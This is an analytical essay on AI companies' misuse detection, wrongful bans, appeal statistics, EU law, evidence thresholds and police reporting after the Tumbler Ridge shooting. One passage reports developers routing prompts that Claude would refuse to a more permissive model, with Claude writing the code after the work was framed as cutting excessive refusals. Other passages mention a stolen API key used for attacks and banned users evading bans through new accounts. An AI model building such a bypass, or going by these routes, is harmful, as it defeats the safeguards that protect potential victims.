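Attackers can also steal access from trustworthy people. In the same group of cases, an intruder stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Partly for this reason, OpenAI requires individual users of its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins, and Anthropic is phasing out ordinary access keys in its own programme.

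Both companies try to limit the damage by keeping some checks on verified users. OpenAI still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access. The company in the example would do better to raise the flagging threshold for verified accounts than to ignore their flags altogether. Its detector could then catch some attackers who pass verification, though it would still wrongly flag a few specialists.

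### Who gets trusted access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, expanded in October 2026, has three levels. Individuals with a paid plan, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The other two, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are for organisations. Applicants must describe their work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls.

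Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, but the reply may be a request for more information. That is tolerable for a planned project but much less useful to someone whose analysis of malicious software stops halfway through an attack. Approval also covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that tests its customers' systems needs separate approval for each service.

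Members usually have to let Anthropic retain their data, so that it can look for misuse and people can review the flags. But a penetration tester's conversations may include details of a client's unfixed weaknesses, and a biologist's may include unpublished research. Anthropic makes exceptions for some organisations that already have an agreement not to retain data. An independent researcher is unlikely to have such an agreement.

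Foreign researchers face obstacles unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It and the US government jointly review new applicants for the highest level of access. The scientists in the five biology cases would probably not have qualified for a similar programme, because Anthropic does not serve the regions where most of them worked.

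Governments can also exclude people directly. OffSeq's *US Gov asks Anthropic to ban 'foreign national' access to Fable, Mythos*, from a partly automated security feed, describes a US order to block all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic disputed the reasons but suspended both models worldwide. Such an order would exclude foreign researchers regardless of their credentials.

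People who can't get verified may also look more suspicious. In the example, the unverified half of the group contains 990 malicious accounts and 499,500 legitimate ones, so the odds that an unverified account is malicious rise from 1:999 to about 1:505, even though these users' behaviour hasn't changed. If the company then lowered its threshold for flagging unverified accounts, it would wrongly flag independent and foreign researchers more often because other people had joined the programme.

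### Where blocked users go

Evidence that false positives prevent useful research is still anecdotal. Matt Brown told Koebler that he was buying hardware to run models himself, because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. Koebler reports that other reverse engineers are also moving toward running their own models.

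These accounts show that some specialists have left or plan to leave, but not how many. People who lose access are more likely to post about their experience than people whose work continues normally, but researchers who quietly abandon a project leave no complaint. Brown's discovery also shows that a block does not necessarily end the research, although someone without his skills or money for hardware might have given up.

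Users whom a company has good reason to stop can also move to other models. In the chikungunya case, the platform's developers wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model instead. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers had described the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

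## Wrongful bans and appeals

A researcher whom an AI company bans by mistake can appeal. The results of such appeals are the main public evidence of how often AI companies ban the wrong people. The most useful figures come from Anthropic, which publishes totals every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
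|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the ban lifted. Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold, so the overturn rate more than tripled. Anthropic published the 2026 totals without explaining the change.

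The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.37% of all bans in that half-year, but neither this figure nor the 10.6% figure can be taken as the share of bans that were wrong.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

A wrongful ban enters these figures only if the user appeals and the reviewer agrees. Reviewers can also lift a correct ban by mistake. In full:

overturned bans = (wrongful bans × share of those users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed) + correct bans that reviewers lift by mistake

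Anthropic publishes only the left-hand side. The table shows three invented sets of values for the right-hand side, each of which would produce exactly 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Other users' appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 52,000 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 0% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
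| 10% | 50% | 0% | 840,000 | 7.4% |

The largest estimate is 16 times the smallest, and all of them are consistent with the public figures. Users did not appeal roughly 11 million bans. Some of those users knew they had broken the rules, but others may have given up on a free account and opened one with a competitor. People who broke the rules also have reason to appeal, since an appeal takes a few minutes and might work.

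The figures also mix very different kinds of ban. If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts were spam accounts created in bulk, banning them would harm no legitimate users, and the 42,000 overturned bans would be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million rather than 0.37% of the total. Inc. Russia (2026) reports a much smaller case, in which Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using 5,400 fake accounts to train its models on Claude's answers.

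Anthropic has also broadened its stated grounds for enforcement. Its reports on late 2024 and early 2025 mentioned only violations of its usage policy. Its report on the second half of 2025 added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have changed what it counted, or only how it described the same count. It kept the same wording in the next report, so the change doesn't explain why bans then rose eightfold.

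Stricter enforcement of the regional rules might explain part of that rise. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic began asking some users for passports in April 2026, and several hundred Russian users lost access in May. That is tiny next to 11.4 million, though it includes only known cases.

The totals are little help in judging detectors for severe misuse because they don't separate regional bans from other bans. If Anthropic bans someone who appears to be in Russia and restores her account when she proves that she lives in Georgia, it has corrected an error about her location. The 42,000 overturned bans could all be of this kind, or they could include thousands of bans on virologists and penetration testers.

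A smaller problem is that Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later reporting period than the ban. A user banned in late December may win an appeal in January, and one banned in late June may wait until July. Because bans rose so steeply, the latest period's count probably leaves out more decisions on its own bans than it includes on earlier ones, which would make 0.37% a little too low.

The jump in the overturn rate is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them. A single fault, such as a bad update, could also be responsible. At the previous rate, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 overturned bans, so a fault that wrongly banned 29,000 people who then appealed would explain the increase.

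A low overturn rate is not always a good sign either, because it can result from careless review. Suppose the service in the running example banned all 100,899 accounts that its detector flagged, and half of the 99,999 legitimate users and a tenth of the malicious ones appealed. If reviewers restored 90% of the legitimate appellants and none of the others, the overturn rate would be about 90%. If careless reviewers restored only 10% of the legitimate appellants, the rate would be about 10%, but about 45,000 legitimate appellants would stay banned instead of about 5,000.

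Even with the good reviewers, about 55,000 legitimate users would stay banned, or about 61 for each malicious user. Appeals can reduce the harm from a detector with poor precision, but they don't help users who never file one.

Anthropic could estimate its rate of wrongful bans far better by reviewing random samples of each kind of ban, whether or not the users had appealed, much as Meta does with removed posts.

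### Figures from other companies

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, does not give worldwide totals for bans and appeals. For the first half of 2026, it gives figures for government requests for user data and for reports of child abuse material, of which OpenAI sent 126,597 to the American clearing house.

OpenAI also publishes figures for the European Union, because the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on content moderation, requires them. These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's totals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the category for suspensions of service includes warnings, and that the company counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content, so the total is not the number of banned users.

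Google's DSA report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its AI assistant, Gemini.

Social media companies report more about complaints. The blog post *DSA appeals do they work* finds from the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 that the platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on. That is nearly four times Anthropic's overturn rate, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic makes a quarter as many mistakes, because the platforms try to detect other things, such as hate speech and nudity, and a complaint may concern one deleted post. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. The platforms also judge their own decisions, as Anthropic does.

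### The Belo case

On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American company that offers international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X that the company had lost its conversation histories and the connections between Claude and its other software. Belo also had access to Gemini, but switching would have meant rebuilding all of this.

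Anthropic's notice mentioned "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy but did not identify any of them. It also said that staff had reviewed the signals to validate the system's findings, according to the text in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Molina said he had no idea which rule Belo had broken. He could appeal only through an online form.

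More than 15 hours after his post went viral, Molina announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts. Anthropic apologised for the inconvenience and told him it had investigated the appeal. "Apparently it was a false positive," he wrote. The phrase is Molina's, but the reversal and apology are strong evidence that Anthropic agreed.

The case is a reason not to rely too much on human review. If the notice was accurate, a person looked at the evidence and still approved a ban that Anthropic withdrew within about a day. The reviewer may have seen only a summary of the signals, or may have trusted the system that produced them.

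It is also unclear whether Molina's appeal would have succeeded so quickly if his post had attracted no attention. He seemed to doubt it, since he added that "Twitter is a service".

Anthropic sent an almost identical notice to a user in Georgia with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). This suggests the sentence about human review is from a template, so it is weak evidence that anyone examined either case closely.

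The people Meduza quotes say that Anthropic banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports for an identity check. One said he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic's list of supported regions doesn't mention citizenship, so if his account is complete, the ban contradicted the company's published rules. But Anthropic had not commented, and Meduza could not establish why the bans occurred.

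### Mistakes and complaints at OpenAI

OpenAI has admitted to a larger error of its own. It wrote on its status page that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and that it was restoring them, but it did not say how many were affected. A copy of the entry, Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), dates the incident to 5 June and lists its duration as 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI also had to repair the affected users' subscriptions and credits.

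An error like this is fairly easy to correct once OpenAI notices it, because the company can restore every affected account without waiting for appeals. When a ban has no obvious technical cause, the user has to persuade someone that the decision was wrong.

Some users say OpenAI did not properly consider their appeals. Their claims are unverified, and people whom OpenAI banned correctly can post the same complaints. In a Russian-language news report, *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a user who had paid for ChatGPT for about four years claimed that OpenAI rejected one appeal within minutes and another in about one minute. Another user said OpenAI took an hour to reject an appeal. In *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a developer blamed a denial on "AI-assisted support".

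If the appeal was rejected in one minute, nobody can have read much of that user's history first. The decision may still have been right, since software could confirm in seconds that someone had opened a new account to get around an earlier ban, for example. But if the software was wrong, an instant rejection leaves the mistake uncorrected.

OpenAI stated in its European report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals from users whose accounts it has terminated. It promises less on its current moderation page, which says OpenAI "may reassess" a decision in light of anything the user adds. The page also warns that misuse of the complaints process can lead to further action. The warning may discourage spam, but it could also discourage an innocent user who has already lost one appeal.

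A dispute on OpenAI's developer forum concerns what happens after such a loss. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, claimed that OpenAI had restored accounts after a mass suspension but left out people who had already appealed and lost. A member of OpenAI's staff replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. (The reply puts the mass suspension on 5 July, so it may refer to another incident or contain a slip.)

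Outsiders can't tell who was right about this ban, but the reply confirms that OpenAI's support staff can't start a second review after a final decision. Under that rule, someone who appeals before the company discovers a fault could be worse off than someone who waits. OpenAI could avoid this by reopening every rejected appeal from the affected period whenever it finds a fault.

### What a useful appeal needs

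A user must know about a ban before appealing it. One ChatGPT subscriber said he learned of his ban only from an error message at login, which he might have mistaken for a technical fault. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of enforcement and give reasons.

The notice also has to state what the user is accused of doing. If the graduate student from the first section loses her account over her questions about a virus, a letter from her laboratory could help clear her. If the company banned her because she seemed to be in an unsupported country, the letter might be useless and she would need proof of address. A notice that mentions only "signals" leaves her to guess which evidence to send.

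Telling users why they were banned makes appeals more accurate as well as fairer. A second review of the same conversations tends to repeat the original mistake, and the appeal is often the first chance for anyone to add information from outside those conversations. Users can provide that information only if they know what they were suspected of.

Someone other than the person who approved the ban should decide the appeal, because that person has already found the evidence convincing. Anthropic's Safeguards team both sends ban notices and investigates appeals, but different members may handle the two stages.

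Neither company gives a deadline on its appeals page. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says replies are taking longer than normal and asks for patience. An open-ended wait can be as bad as a rejection for someone who uses the account for work.

Cost is a poor excuse for the delay. At the pace assumed earlier for human reviewers (ten minutes per case, 30 hours a week), about 85 people working for six months could have read all 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in that period. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans at the same pace would have taken about 2,400 people. Difficult cases need more than ten minutes, but many spam cases need less.

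A successful appeal should also restore the user's data and any lost subscription time. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts, which is useful even to someone whose appeal fails, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. An export can't replace the working connections that Belo lost, so Anthropic needs to keep those intact until the appeal period ends.

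Banning a business account can cut off dozens of people who did nothing wrong. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold for unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review, which is better than relying on one administrator to notice an email.

### Reasons that help offenders

The main argument against giving banned users specific reasons is that attackers can use them to avoid the next ban. Someone who loses ten accounts and learns which message triggered each ban will know a good deal about what the detector flags and can reword his requests accordingly.

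The risk of helping attackers evade detection is a serious objection to revealing exactly how a detector works, especially if it relies on something easy to change, such as a shared payment card or a pattern of login times. It is a much weaker objection to telling banned users which rule they were accused of breaking. A person who asked for help with a nerve agent already knows why the company might ban him. Attackers can also learn from blocked answers, which give them faster feedback than a ban does.

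A company could therefore tell every banned user which rule it applied and the broad subject and dates of the conversations, while withholding the technical signals. A reviewer who had not decided the ban could then check those signals on the user's behalf. Under this compromise, Molina would have learned much more than he did from Anthropic's notice, but it wouldn't help everyone. For example, two scientists who share a laboratory's internet connection can't explain this if they don't know that it counted against them.

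In the running example, an automatic ban would hit 111 legitimate users for every malicious one, so vague notices would confuse 111 people in order to hide information from one. That could still be justified, because the one person might be trying to build a biological weapon. But the ratio suggests that secrecy needs a better justification for ordinary violations, where an offender can do little damage with what they learn from a notice.

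### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some users a legal right to an explanation when they are banned. Under Article 17, a hosting service (one that stores information supplied by its users) must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts an account because of illegal content or content that breaks its terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the outcome. The reasons need only be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which leaves a company some room to protect its detection methods.

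Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Platforms must handle complaints promptly and diligently and reverse unfounded decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and a platform can't decide complaints solely by automated means. The instant automated rejections that ChatGPT users describe would breach this rule if it covered their bans.

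Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Platforms must engage with it in good faith but do not have to follow its decisions.

It is uncertain how many AI bans these articles cover. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which the DSA defines as hosting services that also spread information provided by users to the public. A public store of custom chatbots fits that definition fairly well, but a private conversation with a model does not. Article 17 applies to all hosting services, but only to restrictions based on content that users provide, so it may not cover a ban for living in an unsupported country.

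OpenAI and Anthropic say the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers them only in part. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its DSA reports and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as within the law's scope, and the company notes that the official reporting format does not always suit such a service.

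On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights. That assessment could examine wrongful bans, but designation as a search engine doesn't make ChatGPT subject to Articles 20 and 21 of the Act.

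The designation may also cover only part of the service. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) apply the new duties to ChatGPT's search function and expect many questions about how far those duties reach to stay open until the Commission begins supervising the service. Claude has no such designation. Anthropic says its European user count is well below the threshold of 45 million a month, though Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't depend on that threshold.

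The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, offers another route, whether or not a chatbot is a platform. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

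A freelancer who loses a paid coding assistant in the middle of a project has a stronger claim that the ban had a "similarly significant" effect than someone who loses a free account. The company may reply that a person reviewed the ban, so the decision was not solely automated. The quality of that review then matters legally, and a sentence in a template notice would not be enough to show that the review was adequate.

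Experience with social media suggests these rights can be hard to use even where they clearly apply. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, more than 12,000 of them within its scope, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. As of its first report, the centre covered six social media services and no AI chatbot. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reports that it had ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its decisions, although people with strong cases may be more likely to use the centre.

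Appeals Centre Europe has particular difficulty reviewing account suspensions. In the vast majority of these cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content it needs for an independent review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A similar body for AI services would need access to users' private conversations and the signals that companies most want to keep secret.

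## How much evidence each sanction requires

An appeal comes after the user has lost the account. Before imposing any sanction, a company has to decide how likely misuse must be, and that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a user committed the misuse alleged, C the cost of sanctioning an innocent user, and H the harm that the sanction averts if the user is a real offender. The sanction has an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when:

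p > C / (C + H)

If a wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm and banning a real offender prevents 99 units, a ban is justified only when the probability that the account is malicious is above 1%. For a light check on an account's requests, which does 0.01 units of harm if the user is innocent and prevents 50 units if the user is malicious, the cut-off is about 0.02%. In the running example, about 0.9% of flagged accounts are malicious, so an average flag would easily justify the check but fall just short of justifying a ban.

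H is the harm that the sanction prevents, which may be much less than the harm the offender intends. Suppose an offender intends 1,000 units of harm but has a 90% chance of carrying on through a new account or another company's model. The ban then prevents only 100 units on average. H can be negative if the ban warns the offender and ends monitoring that would have produced better evidence. C is lower when an appeal succeeds quickly and higher when the ban cuts off a whole business.

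The rule applies to each account separately, so a company can't satisfy it by showing that its flags are good enough on average. Suppose H is 199, which makes the cut-off 0.5%, and the 100,899 flagged accounts fall into two groups. The 10,000 with the highest scores include 800 malicious accounts (8%), and the other 90,899 include 100 (0.11%). Banning every flagged account would avert 179,100 units of harm and do 99,999 units of harm to innocent users, for a net benefit of 79,101. Banning only the first group would raise the net benefit to 150,000, because bans in the second group do more than four times as much harm as they avert.

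### Milder measures raise the bar for a ban

The cut-off of 1% assumes that the only alternative to a ban is to do nothing. If a milder measure would already prevent much of the harm, the company should count only the extra harm that the ban averts and the extra cost it imposes:

cut-off for the harsher measure = extra C / (extra C + extra H)

The table adds an intermediate measure to the two in the example. All the values are invented.

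| Measure | C | H | Cut-off compared with doing nothing | Cut-off compared with the next milder measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks on requests | 0.01 | 50 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| No detailed answers on biology | 0.2 | 80 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| Ban | 1 | 99 | 1% | 4% |

With these measures available, a company should ban only users who are at least 4% likely to be malicious. A user who is 0.9% likely to be malicious would lose access to detailed biology answers but keep the account.

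This sanction would barely affect most users, but it could stop a virologist's work. If it does her 0.8 units of harm rather than 0.2, the cut-off for imposing it on her is about 2.6%. A company that uses one average figure for everyone will underestimate the harm to the specialists its detectors flag most often.

OpenAI has been adding measures short of a permanent ban for chats that involve violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* adds that ChatGPT will be able to end the conversation in more serious cases, and that repeated episodes may lead to a temporary suspension. A novelist who gets a vaguer answer about a rifle loses much less than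 one whose account is closed, so OpenAI can reasonably make answers more cautious on weaker evidence than it would need to close an account.

### When the possible harm is catastrophic

The rule seems to permit almost anything if the harm is large enough. Suppose a biological attack would do 10 million times as much harm as a wrongful ban. If banning a malicious user were certain to avert such an attack, the rule would justify banning anyone whose chance of being malicious exceeded about 1 in 10 million. In the running example, 1 account in 100,000 is malicious, so under the rule the company should ban every user, including those it never flagged.

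The value of H is hard to choose. Few people who ask about a weapon could build one, and the few who can have other sources of help. If 1 malicious user in 1,000 is capable of the attack, and a ban has a 10% chance of stopping that person, H falls from 10 million to 1,000 and the cut-off rises to about 0.1%. If blocking the dangerous answers would already prevent 95% of that harm, the ban prevents only 50 more units, and the cut-off rises to about 2%.

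These figures are guesses, and a tenfold change in any of them would matter. If 1 malicious user in 100 were capable of the attack, the last cut-off would be about 0.2%, low enough for an average flag to justify a ban. The objection therefore has some force, especially for a model that offers help nobody can get elsewhere. But it best supports withholding that help from everyone except verified users, which protects against attackers the detector misses and takes little away from most people. Wrongful bans can also do very great harm, since a banned scientist may be working on a vaccine.

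### Fairness and the gatecrasher

A user banned at exactly the 1% cut-off is 99 times as likely to be innocent as guilty. Many people would call that ban unfair even if the benefits outweighed the harms. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the rule gives a cut-off of 10/11, or about 91%.

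On this reading, Blackstone's ratio is only another estimate of C and H, and a sufficiently dangerous offender would override it. A stricter reading is that innocent people have a claim not to be punished on weak evidence, however much others would gain. Even this view can't forbid every wrongful punishment, because any court that convicts people will sometimes make mistakes, so it needs a standard for what kind of evidence is good enough.

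A high probability of guilt may not be enough, as the gatecrasher paradox suggests. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version in which 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten of them have bought tickets. John attended, so he is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher. It seems wrong to convict him on that basis, but fine to convict him on a video that is equally likely to be right.

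Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explains such intuitions by looking at what caused the evidence. In one of her cases, a taxi causes an accident at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That makes Red Cab 60% likely to be responsible, but its share of the taxis has no causal connection with the accident. A witness's report that the taxi looked red is different, because the taxi's colour would explain what the witness saw. Thomson argues that without such a connection, it is "just luck" for the jury if its verdict is true. She doesn't claim that witnesses are more reliable than statistics, and she accepts statistics that have the right causal connection, such as workforce figures that point to an employer's intention to discriminate.

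Enoch and colleagues use a test called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If John had bought a ticket, the attendance figures would have been practically the same and the court would still have convicted him. A video, by contrast, would probably have shown him at the turnstile.

### Resemblance and requests

Suppose a company finds that 99 of the 100 accounts registered through one server belong to people seeking weapons, and it bans all 100. The other account belongs to the graduate student from the first section, who used the server by chance. The ban on her fails the sensitivity test, because her innocence made no difference to the evidence. It also fails Thomson's test, unless something connects the accounts. For example, if one person created them in bulk, this would explain both the shared server and the misuse.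 But the company would then have to show that the student's account was part of the batch.

A ban for a user's own requests seems to do better on both tests. Someone who asks how to get a pathogen past the screening of DNA orders probably wants to evade it, and probably wouldn't have asked without that aim.

But a user's own requests can also fail to show harmful intent. A virologist would ask how to grow a virus whether or not she meant harm, because her work gives her a reason to ask.

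Enoch and colleagues think courts should not exclude statistical evidence just so that their verdicts count as knowledge. They ask whether a parent would choose for a child a criminal justice system whose verdicts count as knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They call the first choice "knowledge fetishism". By the same reasoning, if using information about shared servers reduced wrongful bans, ignoring it would mean banning more innocent users for the sake of a principle about evidence.

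Their own objection to statistical evidence concerns incentives. If a court will convict John because of what the rest of the crowd did, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. Likewise, a user gains nothing by following the rules if a company judges her by her server or country. This is a practical reason to prefer evidence of conduct, and other practical reasons can outweigh it. It also doesn't help the virologist much, because she could avoid suspicion only by giving up her work.

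Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to both tests. He also argues that both imply, implausibly, that a wrongful conviction is always somebody's fault. When a defendant is innocent, his guilt can't have caused the evidence, and a jury that convicts him believes he is guilty when he isn't. Yet a jury can do everything right and still convict someone who was skillfully framed. An AI company could also blamelessly ban an innocent customer if an intruder had taken over the account and used it to plan an attack. Enoch and colleagues allow for such cases, accepting that a misleading witness can fail the sensitivity test. They object that even good statistical evidence fails it.

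Philosophers also disagree about whether sensitivity is the right property. Michael Pardo prefers safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) doubt that safety has the value he attributes to it.

A lawsuit between private parties normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. Thomson's explanation is that a mistake against an innocent defendant in such a case is only slightly worse than a mistake against an injured plaintiff. Even if this lower standard applies to bans, because an AI company isn't a court and a ban takes away a service, it is still 50%, far above the 1% in the example. A company can more easily justify acting on less evidence when the sanction is really a precaution, such as slowing down an account or withholding an answer, because it doesn't accuse anyone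 the way a ban for seeking a biological weapon does.

OpenAI's new limits for teenagers show how a precaution can reasonably depend on group membership. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that ChatGPT will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenage users even when a question "appears harmless". A teenager can't avoid the limit by behaving well, and OpenAI's age prediction will presumably catch some adults by mistake, but most of them will lose little. Evidence that a user seems to be 16 and is asking about guns would still be a terrible reason for a ban.

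### Police reports and Tumbler Ridge

A police report is harder to classify. It is not a punishment, and the police can investigate before they act. But OpenAI can't withdraw it once officers have read it, and the police may go to an innocent person's home.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

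OpenAI has confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it. They considered both banning the account and reporting it to the police. OpenAI did not report it because it found no "credible and imminent planning".

Seal (2026), in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the police. In its first public statement, reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI defended its caution about reporting users, saying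 that unannounced police visits can cause distress and that reports raise privacy concerns.

The ban may have prevented very little. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Even when someone is as dangerous as the reviewers feared, a ban may prevent nothing if that person moves to an account nobody is watching.

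O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its reporting criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. News coverage presented the change as a response to the shooting, but she wrote that OpenAI had been changing its procedure over the several months before her letter, so some of the change may have come before the shooting.

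A named target and a date are strong evidence of a planned attack because people who are only fantasising or writing fiction seldom include them. Removing the requirement for these details should catch more attackers who don't disclose their plans, but it will also catch more people who never planned an attack.

Two other cases show how difficult that distinction is. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a Texas teenager who used ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and employees knew of no violence he had committed since. In an easier case, reported by the Ukrainian news site bzh.life citing the German newspaper Bild, a man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and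 kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and a court later gave him eight years' probation.

The Texas teenager's messages were much more alarming than a virologist's questions, and the evidence came from his own conduct. It is easy to think that OpenAI should have reported him, even though he may never have intended to hurt anyone, and the cost rule supports that view. Suppose an unfounded report does 10 units of harm, ten times as much as a wrongful ban, and a report has a one-in-four chance of preventing an attack that would do 10,000. H is then 2,500, and the cut-off is about 0.4%. Among people at the cut-off, the company would report about 250 harmless people for every attacker, which is very hard to reconcile with Blackstone.

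A low cut-off is more acceptable because the police can obtain evidence the company lacks. CityNews mentions that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had also used a Roblox game that simulated a shooting spree, and had posted online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. No single company could see all of this. A report that led to a discreet search for such evidence would be easier to defend than one that sent armed officers to a house.

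The wording of the report to the police matters for the same reason. Thomson points out that saying "I know" invites others to rely on a claim, and that the speaker needs better grounds when a mistake would hurt those people more. The speaker can instead make a weaker claim, such as "it is highly probable". If only 1 in 200 users who write a certain kind of message goes on to attack anyone, the company should give the police that figure along with the message.

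An independent reviewer could also reduce the harm. According to OpenAI, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material reviews them before sending them to law enforcement. A similar body for threats of violence could dismiss weak reports before they reached local police, though the delay would be dangerous if an attack were imminent.

### Which mistakes anyone sees

OpenAI has faced public criticism and lawsuits for not alerting the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* describes seven lawsuits by the victims' families and a criminal investigation in Florida into ChatGPT's role in another shooting. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*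 (2026) reports that the province also sued in September.

People whom a company wrongly reports have much less influence. They may never learn why the police came, and if they do, they may not want to publicise it. The outcome doesn't reveal the mistake either, because if someone OpenAI reports never attacks anyone, the report may have prevented an attack or the person may always have been harmless. OpenAI also gets no credit for correctly deciding not to report someone.

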